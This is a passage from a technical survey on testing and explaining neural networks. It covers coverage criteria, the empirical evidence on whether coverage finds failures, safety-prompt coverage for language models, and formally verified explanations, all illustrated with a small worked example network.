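Suppose h1 ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1 on the training data. With k = 4, a and b together reach four of the eight sections, or 50%. The failing point reaches no new section, because its h1 of 0.4 lies in the lowest section, which b has already reached with an h1 of 0. With k = 6, the failing point reaches a new section of h1, from 0.33 to 0.67. But the input (0.4, 0.25), which the network answers correctly, reaches the same section with h1 = 0.55. If the tester had tried that input first, the failing point would again have reached no new section.

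Boundary coverage looks outside the recorded range. If U neurons exceed their recorded maximum on some test and L neurons fall below their recorded minimum, then

NBC = (U + L) / (2·N).

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only units that exceed the top of their range, so SNAC = U/N. These criteria measure coverage of unusual inputs, and on ordinary test sets they are usually close to 0. Usman and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 5.55% for ResNet20 and under 1% for three handwritten-digit classifiers. In the example, no valid input can take either unit outside its range, so boundary coverage would stay at 0% however many valid tests were added.

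### Coverage of relations between neurons

Certification guidance for the most critical aircraft software calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision in the program may depend on several conditions, such as "on the ground" and "wheels turning". The tests must show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same.

The version for networks treats neurons in one layer as conditions and neurons in the next layer as decisions. In sign-sign coverage, a pair of tests covers the link from neuron i to neuron j if

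- i switches on or off between the two tests,
- every other neuron in i's layer stays on or stays off, and
- j changes sign.

Three related criteria replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

Sign-sign coverage does better on the example than any criterion above when applied to the links from the hidden units to the score. Both hidden units switch on or off between tests a and b, so those two tests cover neither link. Adding the test (0.5, 0.7), where both units are on and the answer is B, and pairing it with a covers the link from h2. To cover the link from h1, the tester could pair b with (0.9, 0.95), where the score is 0.85 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the network answers A instead of the correct B.

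Every pair that covers the link from h1 contains a failure. If h2 is on in both tests, B is right for both, but the network's answers have to differ, so one is wrong. If h2 is off in both, one of the tests must be (0, 0), which the network also gets wrong. This happens because h2 is on exactly when B is the right answer. Trained neurons rarely match the intended rule this exactly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to larger networks.

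Sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation because it compares pairs of tests. A set of 5,000 tests has about 12.5 million pairs, each of which may involve many pairs of neurons. Usman and colleagues reduced the computation by treating groups of neurons as single units.

Another criterion, NLC, measures how widely the values in a layer spread and how they vary together. Yuan, Pang and Wang introduced it in 2023. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself:

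NLC = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|.

Implementations may also divide this sum by the number of terms. For a and b, the variances are 0.5625 and 0.09 and the covariance is −0.225, so the sum is 0.5625 + 0.09 + 2·0.225 = 1.10. Adding the failing point lowers the sum to 0.74, because the new values lie near the middle of the old ones. A variant called NLC+ ignores any test that would lower the sum, but its result then depends on the order of the tests.

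### Surprise, mutants and scenarios

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, compares a test with the training data. It treats the neuron values for each input as a point in space. One version estimates how probable the test's point is, given the training points, and takes the negative logarithm. The other divides two distances:

DSA = d₁/d₂.

Here d₁ is the distance from the test to the nearest training point with the same predicted label, and d₂ is the distance from that training point to the nearest one with a different label. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of possible surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

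If a and b were the only training data, the failing point would have a surprise of 0.72/1.62 = 0.45, lower than the 0.53 for the input (0.6, 0.55), which the network answers correctly. Surprise measures how unfamiliar an input is, which doesn't determine whether the network answers it correctly.

Mutation testing measures how well a test set detects deliberate damage to the network. The tester makes altered copies of the network, called mutants, for example by changing a weight or removing a neuron. A test kills a mutant if the original network answers it correctly and the mutant does not. The simplest mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. A surviving mutant counts against the tests, even though fault injection, which alters the network in much the same way, treats a harmless fault as evidence of the network's resilience.

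The two sign changes from the fault-injection example make suitable mutants. Test a kills the one that reverses h1's weight, and test b kills the other. A third mutant, which replaces the constant −0.5 in the network's score with 0, survives both tests, so the mutation score is 2 out of 3. This is helpful because the same constant causes the failure at (0.35, 0.3). But the tester can add the test (0.5, 0.7), which the original network gets right. This kills the third mutant and raises the mutation score to 100% without revealing the failure.

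All these criteria apart from the mutation score require access to neuron values. Scenario coverage instead lists the situations in which people will use the system. For a car, a tester might combine five kinds of weather, three light levels and four road types, which gives 60 scenarios. Covering only every pair of conditions takes far fewer tests, at least 20 here, but may miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine.

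For the example network, the tester could divide the inputs by whether x1 or x2 is larger, whether they differ by less than 0.1, and whether both are below 0.5. That gives eight scenarios, and a and b cover two. One of the other six has x1 slightly larger and both inputs low. The network fails on about 89% of the inputs in that scenario, so a single random test there would probably reveal the problem. This works only if the tester thought to treat close, low inputs as a separate case. ISO 21448, the 2022 successor to ISO/PAS 21448, addresses this difficulty by having developers look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about.

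| Criterion | Tests a and b | After adding the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | 50% | 50% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 6 | 33% | 42% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0% | 0% |
| NLC | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Mutation score, three mutants | 67% | 67% |
| Scenario coverage, eight scenarios | 25% | 38% |

### Generating tests and judging their results

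Coverage can also guide a search for new tests. DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) starts from an input that several networks label the same way. It then follows the gradient to change the input, lowering one network's score for that label while keeping the others' scores high. It also raises the value of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks then disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In the example network, a and b already activate both units, so the coverage part of the search would have no neuron left to target.

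Most later tools use a loop borrowed from testing ordinary software. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the tool starts with a pool of seed inputs and repeatedly mutates them. It keeps mutants that increase coverage, mutates them again, and stops when coverage reaches a target or time runs out. DeepHunter, a well-known example, changes images in nine ways, such as adjusting the brightness, adding noise, rotating or blurring.

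The loop produces inputs without labels, so the tester needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. A metamorphic relation specifies how the output should respond to a known change in the input, and it can serve as a partial oracle. DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, adds effects such as rain or fog to road images and treats a large change in steering angle as a failure, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct angle.

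For the example network, swapping x1 and x2 should reverse the answer unless the two are equal. Swapping the values in a gives (0.3, 0.9), and the answer changes from A to B as it should. Swapping the values in (0.35, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0.35), where the score is 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.3. The network answers B for both inputs, so one of the answers must be wrong. But a network that always gave the wrong answer would also pass this test, so passing it is limited evidence of correctness.

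A relation also has to hold for the task. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, decided against swapping words when they generated tests for language models. Swapping the nouns in a sentence about seeing a man with a telescope changes its meaning, so a different answer might be correct. They instead used synonyms, changes of tense and repetition, which are safer but can still alter the meaning.

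### Whether coverage measures variety

Supporters of coverage hope that a network tested with high coverage has fewer hidden failures. The argument has three premises:

- Higher coverage means that the tests exercise more varied behaviour.
- More varied tests find more failures.
- Developers can repair what the tests find, so fewer failures remain.

The evidence for the claim about variety is fairly good. Ren and colleagues tested it on transformer language models, using 5,000 texts that each model had classified correctly. They made a less varied set of the same size by taking a small subset of the texts and adding many slightly altered copies, then made a larger set the same way. If a criterion measures variety, its value should be highest for the original texts, then for the larger set with copies, then for the smaller one.

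They compared BERT, T5 and Llama 2 under 11 configurations of the criteria, and reported the expected order in 26 of the 33 cases. One of the 26 is an error, because the printed NLC+ value for T5 is lower for the original texts (0.479) than for the larger set of copies (0.481). This hardly affects the conclusion that coverage didn't just reflect the number of tests, since the larger set still usually had lower coverage than the original.

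In another experiment, Ren and colleagues varied the number of categories. They compared coverage for 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. In two of the three exceptions, BERT's neuron coverage was already so close to 100% that the second category added nothing measurable.

These contrasts were large, though, and a tester would rarely need a coverage tool to notice that a test set contained only one category or thousands of near-copies. Two carefully collected test sets would probably differ much less, and the experiments don't establish that measuring coverage would reveal which was more varied.

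### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Researchers have often supported a new criterion by adding adversarial examples to a test set and reporting that coverage rose. But almost any new input can raise coverage, whether the network gets it right or wrong. To separate the effect of wrong answers from that of new inputs, Ren and colleagues made 5,000 altered texts that changed a model's answer and 5,000 with similar alterations that didn't, then added each group separately to the original texts.

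The erroneous texts raised coverage only slightly more than the harmless ones. For models that use only the decoder part of a transformer, such as Llama 2, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and 21.6 points with the harmless alterations. The average extra coverage is 0.32% in the study's abstract, 0.28% in its results, and about 0.23 percentage points when calculated from the rounded values in its table. Whichever figure is right, about 95% of the increase would have occurred without any errors.

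The extra coverage was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons, so errors probably do show up to some degree in the neurons' values. The effect may be weak partly because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's value over all the words in a text, which could largely hide an error that depends on one word.

Work on image classifiers had already raised similar doubts. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues argued that earlier coverage-guided tools had found failures more because they searched for adversarial inputs than because they increased coverage. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence that adversarial examples are spread throughout the sections that coverage criteria define.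 If so, reaching a new section gives no particular reason to expect a failure there.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of search by adding a reward for higher neuron coverage to PGD, the gradient search described earlier. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this made PGD worse at generating adversarial examples. That is direct evidence against the premise that raising coverage helps find failures.

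Yang and colleagues then repeated and extended a 2020 study by Shenao Yan and colleagues. They compared DeepHunter with PGD and with a one-step gradient attack that needs less computation, using four sets of images. The networks misclassified significantly more of the inputs from the gradient attacks than from DeepHunter (p < 0.001). This is expected, because gradient attacks are designed to cause wrong answers. A gradient attack is therefore the better choice for a tester who only wants many failures, but the result doesn't show that coverage adds nothing to an otherwise random search.

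Ren and colleagues made that second comparison by using each method to generate 10,000 new texts from 1,000 seed texts and counting how many changed a model's answer.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Approximate added time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
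| All three together | 2,045 | 265 s |

The abstract gives the gain from all three criteria as 4.56%, but the introduction gives 3.35%. The counts support a gain of 4.56 percentage points, because the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. No result in the study supports 3.35%. The combined search found 29% more adversarial texts, while neuron coverage alone added only 15, or 0.15 percentage points.

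A 29% gain could be worthwhile, but random mutation should find another 456 adversarial texts in about 2,870 more attempts. Coverage saves time only if those attempts would take longer than 265 seconds. The guided search also mutated successful texts again, whereas the random search seems to have mutated only the originals, so part of the gain may come from making more changes to each text. A random search that kept and remutated the same number of texts would be a fairer comparison.

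### Whether retraining turns coverage into robustness

A programmer can usually fix a bug by correcting the line that causes it, but developers of neural networks usually add the failed tests to the training data and retrain, which changes many weights at once. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained network can be so different that it is effectively a new one.

They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which gave 100 networks. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with CLEVER, which estimates how much an input can change before the network's answer changes.

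Dong and colleagues used the same test set for all networks of a given task, so they tested whether networks with higher coverage on that set were more robust. They did not test the claim made by supporters of coverage, that a test set with higher coverage reveals more failures in a single network.

In a more relevant experiment, they compared the rise in coverage from adding adversarial examples with the change in robustness after retraining. For almost every coverage criterion, the two were not significantly correlated, and the few significant correlations were negative. The rise in coverage was therefore a poor predictor of how much retraining would improve robustness.

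Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing DeepHunter's failed tests into those that increased coverage and those that didn't. They retrained networks on each group and compared them on 11 quality measures. None of the differences was statistically significant, although for two measures the p-value was as low as 0.079, so a small effect remains possible. In a separate experiment, they kept adding coverage-increasing tests to the training data, and none of the quality measures improved steadily.

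Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), and networks retrained against gradient attacks did worse on DeepHunter's tests than before (p = 0.024). They still did worse when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes that a gradient attack could also make. This restriction excluded transformations such as rotation, to which Shenao Yan and colleagues had attributed a similar result.

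### What defenders of coverage can still claim

That last result is the best argument in defense of coverage. If training against gradient attacks doesn't repair the failures that DeepHunter finds, the two methods find different failures, and a tester who uses only the method that finds more will miss some. However, DeepHunter's transformations might produce these failures even without guidance from coverage, and Yang and colleagues didn't test that separately.

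Another reply is that the early criteria were too crude. NLC was supposed to improve on them, but in the experiments by Ren and colleagues it fell when they added adversarial texts, much as it does in the small example. Causality-aware coverage measures the share of connections between neurons for which the tests reveal a causal effect. It did better, rising more with erroneous texts than with harmless ones for all three kinds of transformer (p < 0.01). The difference was at most half a percentage point, so the measure is promising but not yet a practical way to find errors.

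In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2024), Ming Yan and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that structural criteria and measures such as surprise can complement each other. This fits the result for three combined criteria in the table above, but combining criteria also makes testing slower. For tasks that generate text, the combined search took about 7,700 extra seconds, compared with 2,100 for neuron coverage alone.

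Labelling tests is expensive, and the evidence best supports using coverage for the more modest purpose of helping a developer choose a varied subset to label. This use relies only on the premise about variety, and the developer can check it by comparing the chosen subset with a random one of the same size.

### Coverage for safety tests of language models

A language model's developer may want to know whether a set of harmful prompts covers enough kinds of harm. Neuron coverage measures this poorly because a harmless question about cooking also activates new neurons. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring only the part of the model's activity that relates to safety.

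Their method first runs the model on 100 harmful prompts and records its internal values, h(x), in the middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these values vary most. For each direction vⱼ, the activation of a new prompt x is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ·(h(x) − μ),

where μ is the average of h over the 100 prompts. Three of RACC's six criteria apply familiar ideas to single directions: whether some prompt activates a direction above a threshold, whether it is ever among the strongest two, and how many sections of its range the prompts reach. The others look at combinations, such as pairs of directions that are active together or groups of similar harmful prompts that the tests reach.

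Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. When they added harmless prompts to a set from SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories, the average of five neuron-level criteria rose by 21.56%, but RACC's average rose by only 0.76%. When they replaced some harmful prompts with harmless ones, RACC fell by about 5%, while the neuron-level average rose by about 17%. A developer relying on neuron coverage could therefore have made the test set worse while believing it had improved.

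It is less clear whether RACC can identify prompts that make a model fail. Adding successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, raised average coverage by about 7.7%, while adding the same number of other harmful prompts raised it by 5.8%. For Vicuna, one of the models, both increases were about 7.6%. On a second collection, ORBench, successful jailbreaks raised coverage more, by 17.89%.

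The choice of the first 100 prompts limits what RACC can measure. If none of them involve financial fraud, for example, the directions may not represent it, and a test set could have high coverage without any prompts on that subject. Principal component analysis also finds whatever distinguishes the prompts, which might include their length or style as well as the type of harm. RACC requires access to the model's internal values, so outside testers can't use it on a commercial model without the developer's help.

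### Coverage in testing standards

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and related criteria such as sign-sign coverage. Technical reports give information and guidance without setting requirements, so this one doesn't oblige developers to reach any particular coverage percentage. Usman and colleagues think structural criteria are more likely than others to be used in certifying safety-critical networks, because they resemble measures that certifiers already use.

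Coverage of neuron pairs only partly resembles code coverage in aircraft software, where engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. Uncovered code indicates that a test or requirement is missing or that the code should not be there, and the engineers can find out which. No requirement corresponds to a pair of neurons, so an engineer can add a test that covers an uncovered pair but can't tell what that test should check.

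## Explaining what a network does with tests and proofs

The engineer's last question was why the example network outputs A at the point a = (0.9, 0.3). Answering it requires finding what the output depends on, whereas the first three questions call for a verdict on the network or its tests. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision it describes is bad.

A local explanation covers a network's output for one input, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs. The example network is small enough to explain globally in one line. It outputs A exactly when x2 is less than both 2·x1 − 0.5 and 1.5·x1 − 0.25. An engineer can compare this with the intended rule, which is to output A when x2 is at most x1. Larger networks have too many on-off patterns for such a summary, so most methods either explain one output at a time or look for the part of the network that produces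 a particular behaviour.

### Importance scores

Many local methods give each input an importance score, and those that need the least computation use the gradient. At a, the network's score rises by 2 per unit of x1 and falls by 1 per unit of x2, so x1 appears twice as important. At b = (0.2, 0.8), the rates are 1 and −1, so the two inputs appear equally important. But if x1 stays at 0.2, the network outputs B whatever x2 is, because the score is at most −0.1. If x2 stays at 0.8 and x1 rises to 1, the score is 0.7 and the output changes to A. The gradient does not show this difference because it describes only the network's behaviour very close to b.

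LIME and the usual versions of SHAP examine the network's behavior farther from the input by running it on many altered copies of that input. Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets) use samples to search for a set of input features that nearly determines the answer. All of these methods can miss rare combinations of feature values. For example, the network answers A at (0.82, 0.3). If x1 stays at 0.82 and x2 varies, the answer changes to B only when x2 is 0.98 or more. A tester who tries 20 random values of x2 has about a two-in-three chance of missing this change and concluding that x1 alone determines the answer.

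### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs which, held at their values, fix the prediction whatever the other inputs do within a stated range. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define a set S as sufficient for a network N at an input x if

N(x_S; z_rest) = N(x) for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here (x_S; z_rest) takes the inputs in S from x and the rest from z. Sufficiency is local robustness with the inputs in S held fixed, so a verifier that can prove local robustness can also prove sufficiency.

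Suppose x1 stays at 0.9 and x2 can take any value from 0 to 1. The score is lowest at x2 = 1, where h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.1 and y = 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the network always answers A and x1 alone is a sufficient explanation. The value of x2 alone is not sufficient, because if x2 stays at 0.3 and x1 drops to 0, the score is 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 and the network answers B.

This explanation describes the network correctly, and it exposes a defect. At (0.9, 1) the network answers A, but the right answer is B because x1 is smaller than x2. Under the intended rule, x1 alone could guarantee the answer A only if it were 1. The verifier can find what the answer depends on without the rule, but somebody who knows the rule has to notice that the dependence is wrong.

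The explanation also depends on how far the free inputs may move:

| Largest change to a free input | Smallest sufficient explanation at a |
|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | No inputs at all |
| From 0.32 to just below 0.5 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 0.5 or more | x1 |

When the range is below 0.32, the network is locally robust at a, so its answer stays the same even with both inputs free. The empty explanation is correct, but it doesn't show the engineer which input matters. A wider range is more informative here, although for an image it would also include pictures that no longer show the same object.

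### Finding an explanation by deletion

Holding every input fixed always guarantees the prediction, so the task is to find a smaller set that also does. The deletion algorithm starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each input, it runs a verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the input stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the input again. It stops after trying each input once.

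The resulting set is minimal, meaning that removing any input from it would make it insufficient. For each input left in the set, the algorithm found a counterexample when it tried to free that input. Freeing other inputs later only adds to the points the network could receive, so the counterexample remains valid and the algorithm doesn't need to recheck the input.

The algorithm makes one query per input, or 784 queries for an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Later queries tend to be harder because more pixels can vary at once.

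The order of the queries can change the result. At point a, with changes of up to 0.35 allowed, an algorithm that tries x1 first can free it, because the score stays at 0.3 or above. It can't then free x2 as well, because the network outputs B at (0.55, 0.65), so the explanation is x2. An algorithm that starts with x2 ends with x1 as the explanation. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only one could easily believe that the other input is irrelevant.

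### What a timeout does to the guarantee

If the verifier runs out of time while checking an input, the safe response is to keep that input fixed. The final set of fixed inputs is still sufficient, because the verifier has proved that the free inputs can't change the network's answer, but the set may include unnecessary inputs.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports results for a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, which its developers had trained to be easier to verify. The verifier had 60 seconds per query. For three digits, the average explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexample for any of those pixels, so none was proven necessary.

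They propose sorting the inputs into three groups: those the verifier has proved can be free, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it can't decide. Later queries also free the undecided inputs, which gives the search more ways to change the answer. On the same three digits, this took about 74 minutes per image, and on average it found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. Fixing all of these pixels, about 457, still guarantees the prediction.

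These counterexamples are weaker evidence than the standard algorithm's, because they may depend on changes to undecided inputs. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the method on a small tumour classifier with nine inputs. The standard algorithm proves that the eighth input can be free. The new algorithm can't decide the seventh input, so it leaves that input free and then finds a counterexample for the eighth. It therefore marks the eighth input as decisive, although the eighth didn't need to be fixed as long as the seventh was. The example also breaks the formal definition's requirement that the verifier could not have proved any further input free.

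### Faster searches

Freeing many inputs in a single query can save time. FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, first tries to free them all, then halves the group whenever a proof fails. Once a proof fails on a single input, it switches to trying one input at a time. It also starts each search for a counterexample at the point where the previous search came closest to a wrong answer, and changes only the new input. On a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 for halving alone. The switch to single inputs matters because halving alone was slower than trying the inputs one by one on the large digit classifier.

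FaVeX orders the inputs by freeing each one alone and calculating how close the network could come to a wrong answer, starting with those that bring it least close. On the traffic signs, this gave explanations averaging 287 pixels, compared with 852 for an older ordering. A more recent ordering from another group had already given 290, so most of that improvement isn't due to FaVeX.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the size of the network instead. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the possible outputs to cover the error that merging introduces. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, their program runs the counterexample on the original network. If the original's answer changes too, the input has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program separates some of the merged neurons and tries again.

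In one example, a network has three inputs and chooses between two classes, and holding the third input fixed is enough to guarantee class 2. When three hidden neurons are merged into one, the score for class 1 could range from 4 to 28 and the score for class 2 from 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. When only two neurons are merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, so the check succeeds on a network that is still smaller than the original.

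On three sets of images, this reduced the total time by 36% to 56% without changing the final explanation. It also gives smaller explanations when time is short. After 100 seconds on an MNIST digit, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS on 100 images from each set. At most 25% were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. Anchors is designed to find only a nearly sufficient set, but a user who reads its output as a guarantee would usually be wrong. Anchors took about half a second per digit, the proofs took two minutes, and SIS took more than five minutes.

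### The smallest explanation

A minimal explanation isn't always the smallest one. Suppose an applicant's loan score is 1 point above the approval threshold. Freeing income can lower the score by at most 0.9, and freeing age or debt by at most 0.4 each. If the algorithm frees income first, it can't free anything else, because the total reduction could reach 1.3. The explanation is then age and debt. If it frees age and debt first, the reduction is at most 0.8 and the explanation is income alone, which is also minimal but half the size.

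According to Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, finding the smallest set for an ordinary network can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They show that the task is much easier for neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each input and add up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

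The loan score is of this kind. Each free input can lower the total by up to a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs do, so it is best to free the inputs with the smallest reductions first. For each small network, a verifier narrows down the largest possible reduction only until the program can put the inputs in order. The program can process all the inputs in parallel. A binary search then finds how many inputs from the start of the list can be free at once, which takes about ten queries for 1,000 inputs.

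Developers usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output at sampled points. In one example from Bassan and colleagues, the sampled points miss a dip in the output for the second input. The plots therefore suggest that the first input alone guarantees a positive result, although the dip is deep enough to reverse it.

However, an additive model can't represent cases where the effect of one input depends on another. It could represent the intended rule for the running example with the score x1 − x2, but recognising an object in a photograph depends on how the pixels combine.

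### Bounds on exact Shapley values

A Shapley value gives each input a share of the score. For input i of n, SHAP defines it as

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. The value v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep their values and the rest take values from background data. The formula averages the difference that input i makes to this score over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

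With b as the only background point, the scores for a are v(∅) = −1.1, v({x1}) = 0.5, v({x2}) = −0.5 and v({x1, x2}) = 1.0. Adding x1 raises the score by 1.6 if it comes first and by 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.55. The value for x2 is 0.55, and the two values sum to 2.1, the difference between the scores at a and b.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, avoid listing them all by applying branch and bound to the subsets. Their program, VeriSHAP, uses linear bound propagation to find the smallest and largest difference that an input could make in a whole group of subsets. It multiplies these limits by the group's total weight and adds up the results. If the limits are too far apart, it splits a group into subsets that contain some chosen input and subsets that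 don't. A group defined by s such choices, r of which include the input, has a weight of

1/[(s + 1)·C(s, r)],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. For x1 in the example, a single group with perfect limits would give a value between 1.5 and 1.6. Splitting on x2 gives two groups that each weigh 1/2, and the value is exactly 1.55.

Boetius and colleagues divided a digit image into 64 blocks, which have more than 10¹⁹ subsets. VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because many subsets had the same score, and the main pattern was visible after 25 seconds. On tabular data, an existing program that lists every subset was faster with up to 20 inputs but ran out of memory beyond that, while VeriSHAP computed exact values with up to 25. For a dataset with 60 inputs, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output. It couldn't find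 tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, so the number of inputs is a poor predictor of difficulty.

A single run of a sampling estimator takes much less time than VeriSHAP, but it doesn't show how large the error is. On a dataset about mushrooms, VeriSHAP computed the exact SHAP values in 25 seconds. It took 346 seconds to run KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, 100 times to see how much its results varied. VeriSHAP's results can also serve as a reference for judging estimators on larger problems than before.

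An exact Shapley value still depends on the background data. If the background for the example is (0, 0) instead of b, the Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 1.8 and −0.3. x2 then appears to count against answer A, whereas with b it appeared to support it. Both results are exact, so greater precision can't determine which background suits the engineer's question.

### Explanations aimed at one alternative

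A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the answer. For point a, the nearest counterfactual is (0.58, 0.62). Each input has moved by 0.32 and the score is exactly 0, so the network answers B. A search could find this point, but showing that no closer one exists requires a proof.

A semifactual explanation instead describes a change that would not alter the answer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* presents ViTaX, a program that proves such statements about one alternative class chosen by the user. In the paper's main example, the network is most likely to confuse a stop sign with "no passing", but mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. An ordinary sufficient explanation has to rule out every other class, so the class most easily confused with the correct one may determine its size.

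ViTaX ranks the inputs by how strongly they affect the choice between the current class and a chosen alternative. It then looks for the longest list of top-ranked inputs that can all change by up to ε without the alternative overtaking the current class. It can use binary search because a longer list only makes this condition harder to satisfy. In an example with 16 inputs, it tests the first 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5, and finds that the longest such list has 5 inputs.

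ViTaX lets the listed inputs vary and fixes the others, which is the reverse of a sufficient explanation. At a, the network's score is more sensitive to x1, so ViTaX ranks x1 first. With ε = 0.35, changing x1 alone can't produce B, but changing both inputs can. ViTaX would therefore report that the answer remains A even if x1 changes by up to 0.35. The same calculation showed earlier that x2 was a sufficient explanation.

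The condition behind this guarantee compares only two classes, although the paper describes the guarantee as a proof that the classification persists. A third class could score higher than both, so a stop sign with this guarantee might still be classified as "no passing". That may be acceptable to a user who cares only about confusion with a speed limit sign, as long as the user is right that this is the dangerous confusion.

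### Testing a circuit by ablation and patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's answer by its internal parts. A typical hypothesis is that a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons or larger components, is responsible for some behaviour. To test this, they leave the circuit working, replace ("patch") the values of everything outside it, and check whether the output stays nearly the same. Zero patching, a form of ablation, sets the outside values to 0. Mean patching uses their averages over many inputs, and other versions copy them from a run on a different input.

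Setting a neuron's value to zero is the same change as crashing it in a fault-injection test. A resilience tester hopes the output won't change whichever neuron crashes, while a researcher studying circuits expects zeroing parts inside the circuit to change the output clearly and zeroing parts outside it to leave the output unchanged.

Suppose someone claims that h1 alone produces the answer at a. A crash of h1 changes the answer to B, which supports the claim that h1 is needed. To test whether it is enough, the researcher leaves h1 at 1.5 and replaces h2:

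| Value given to h2 | Score at a | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, its ordinary value at a | 1.0 | A |
| 0.3, its mean over a and b | 0.7 | A |
| 0.6, its value at b | 0.4 | A |
| 1, its value at (0, 1) | 0 | B |

The claim passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. Zero patching tests nothing here because h2 is already 0. In larger networks, researchers have also criticised it as arbitrary, because 0 may be unlike any value a component produced during training.

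### Proving that a circuit matches the network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces these individual tests with proofs. Its first guarantee is that, with the parts outside the circuit fixed at chosen values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region. In the example, h2 is 0 at every point within 0.2 of a, so h1 with zero patching reproduces the score exactly there. Over the whole unit square, the two outputs can differ by as much as 1.

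The second guarantee covers patching. For each reference input, the circuit's output must stay within δ when the outside parts take any values that some input in a stated region would produce. At a, if the region is the whole square, h2 can take any value from 0 to 1, so the claim about h1 holds only if δ is at least 1.

To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. For the second, the copy receives the reference input, while the full network receives another input and supplies the patched values.

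The greedy search started with the whole network and removed one component at a time if the remaining circuit still matched the network. One version checked the match on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof that it held over the whole input region. Both versions were run on 100 batches of inputs from four image datasets, and the circuits found by sampling were then checked to see how many matched over the whole region.

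| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average components, sampled | Average components, proved | Average time for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

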